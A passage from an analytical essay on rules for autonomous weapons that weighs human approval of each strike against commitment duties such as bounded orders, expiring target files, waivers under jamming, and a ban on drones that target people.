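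The ban makes a difference in only one row, but there it doesn't depend on an alert operator or a well-written order. It does not protect the crew of an artillery gun, since the drones target the gun, not people. Someone who objects to machines killing people at all may find that distinction unconvincing.

The harvester is the hardest case for the commitment view, because everyone could comply with all five duties and the farmer would still die. His family could find out who accepted the software's error rate, which they might not learn otherwise, but an operator with a clear picture might have saved his life. The old warehouse file is equally awkward for the decision view, because the officer did everything the rule on approval requires.

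Expiry dates for target files would add work, though perhaps not much. Suppose a database holds 20,000 fixed sites and an analyst needs half an hour to compare each with recent images. Renewing every entry once a year would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time analysts. A yearly renewal would have given analysts several chances to correct the entry for the school in Minab before the strike, but only if someone looked at the images each time.

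### Objections to rules on commitments

Intent is hard to put into software. Annett and Giordano wrote in 2025 that AI systems could not yet interpret it accurately, but the following year they proposed encoding it. Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy guns from shelling a town and orders drones to destroy them. If the crews abandon the guns and flee, the commander has what she wanted, but the drones keep attacking. A human subordinate would probably ask whether the remaining attacks were still worth the risk.

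The five duties don't require an army to encode its whole purpose. A machine can keep to a boundary or a deadline without understanding why it exists, and a short deadline limits the damage when the order doesn't match the purpose well. However, these limits will sometimes stop the drones while a dangerous gun is still firing. Some legal terms also can't be reduced to boundaries. For example, nobody can write down in advance how many civilian deaths would be excessive in every situation, so armies would have to keep machines away from places where that question is likely to arise.

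Commitments also become outdated when conditions change. With the cautious setting for white vans, the army hit six vans with bombs and five harmless ones. If it uses the same setting in a district where only one van in 1,000 carries a bomb, it will hit about five harmless vans for every 0.6 with bombs. Harmless vans will then make up 89% of those it hits, up from 45%, although nobody has changed the software. A permission should therefore lapse after a fixed time, or sooner if the army moves the system to a new place or the enemy changes tactics.

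Officials may respond by renewing permissions without reviewing them. They would be under less pressure than an officer approving strikes, but the evidence on approval gives no reason to expect a renewal form to make people careful. Renewal would have to require actual work, such as obtaining a new image or running a new test. A reviewer could then repeat a random sample of renewals to see whether the evidence supported them.

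The biggest problem for outsiders is secrecy. Armies won't publish live orders, and GC REAIM observes that secrecy makes an adversary's systems harder to verify. A state could claim to have careful limits and expiry dates while its commanders ignored them. But rules on approval are also hard to verify. The same drone can fly with or without a human approving each target, and an inspector who takes it apart may not be able to tell which happened.

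Records can help after an attack if the army can't alter them without detection. When a commander issues an order, the army could publish its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that reveals practically nothing about the text but changes if anyone alters a word. An inquiry that later obtained the order could check that it was the original. The inquiry would need a government willing to hand over the text, and it couldn't detect an order whose fingerprint the army never published. Publishing fingerprints would help parliaments and courts at home more than it would reassure an enemy.

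The political objection is that talking about commitments may help states avoid a ban. Santoro wants the debate to shift from autonomy to architecture, and a government that opposes a treaty could use his argument to claim that well-designed weapons need no prohibition. Rules about paperwork might also make weapons that target people look respectable. Nothing suggests that Santoro or Annett and Giordano intended this, but the risk is real because opponents of a treaty are already looking for reasons not to sign one.

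Supporters of the commitment view can reply that the duties they propose could be as binding as a ban, and that states that refuse a ban might still agree to keep records. If a government would never have signed a ban, a duty to record its orders is a gain, but a government that was close to signing could accept the duty to avoid the ban. Supporters could reduce this danger by asking for the ban as well, which their view allows.

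### Putting the rules together

Most of these rules are compatible. For planned strikes on fixed sites, a law could forbid officers from approving any target whose database entry has expired, and also require them to look at a recent image from outside the database. Renewing the entry would protect against old errors, and checking the image would protect against recent changes.

The rules conflict over weapons meant to keep attacking after they lose contact. A strict duty of approval forbids these attacks, while the commitment duties allow them within limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the loss of communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, and also the situation in which mistakes are most dangerous. Its waiver offers a possible compromise, in which approval would be the normal rule and a commander who wanted an exception would have to meet all five commitment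 duties.

Under such a law, the brigade commander could ask a superior for a waiver to attack artillery in a smaller area with no known civilians, for 20 minutes and with at most four attacks. The superior would be accountable for granting it, and the forward observer and others could recall the drones while the link worked. If the enemy jammed the link, the drones could keep attacking, but only until the 20 minutes ended. A convoy that arrived in that time would still be in danger, so the waiver would be hard to justify near a road that refugees were likely to use.

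In a war with constant jamming, commanders might ask for a waiver on almost every mission, and approval would become the exception. Congress or another legislature could watch for this if it received the numbers of waivers and missions. It could also let the power to grant waivers expire, so that the armed forces had to justify it again.

The ban on weapons that target people could not allow waivers. A soldier can surrender in seconds, much faster than anyone can amend an order, and people who object to such weapons on grounds of dignity would not accept even a well-documented exception. A state that wants drones to hunt infantry might therefore accept every other rule and still refuse to sign.
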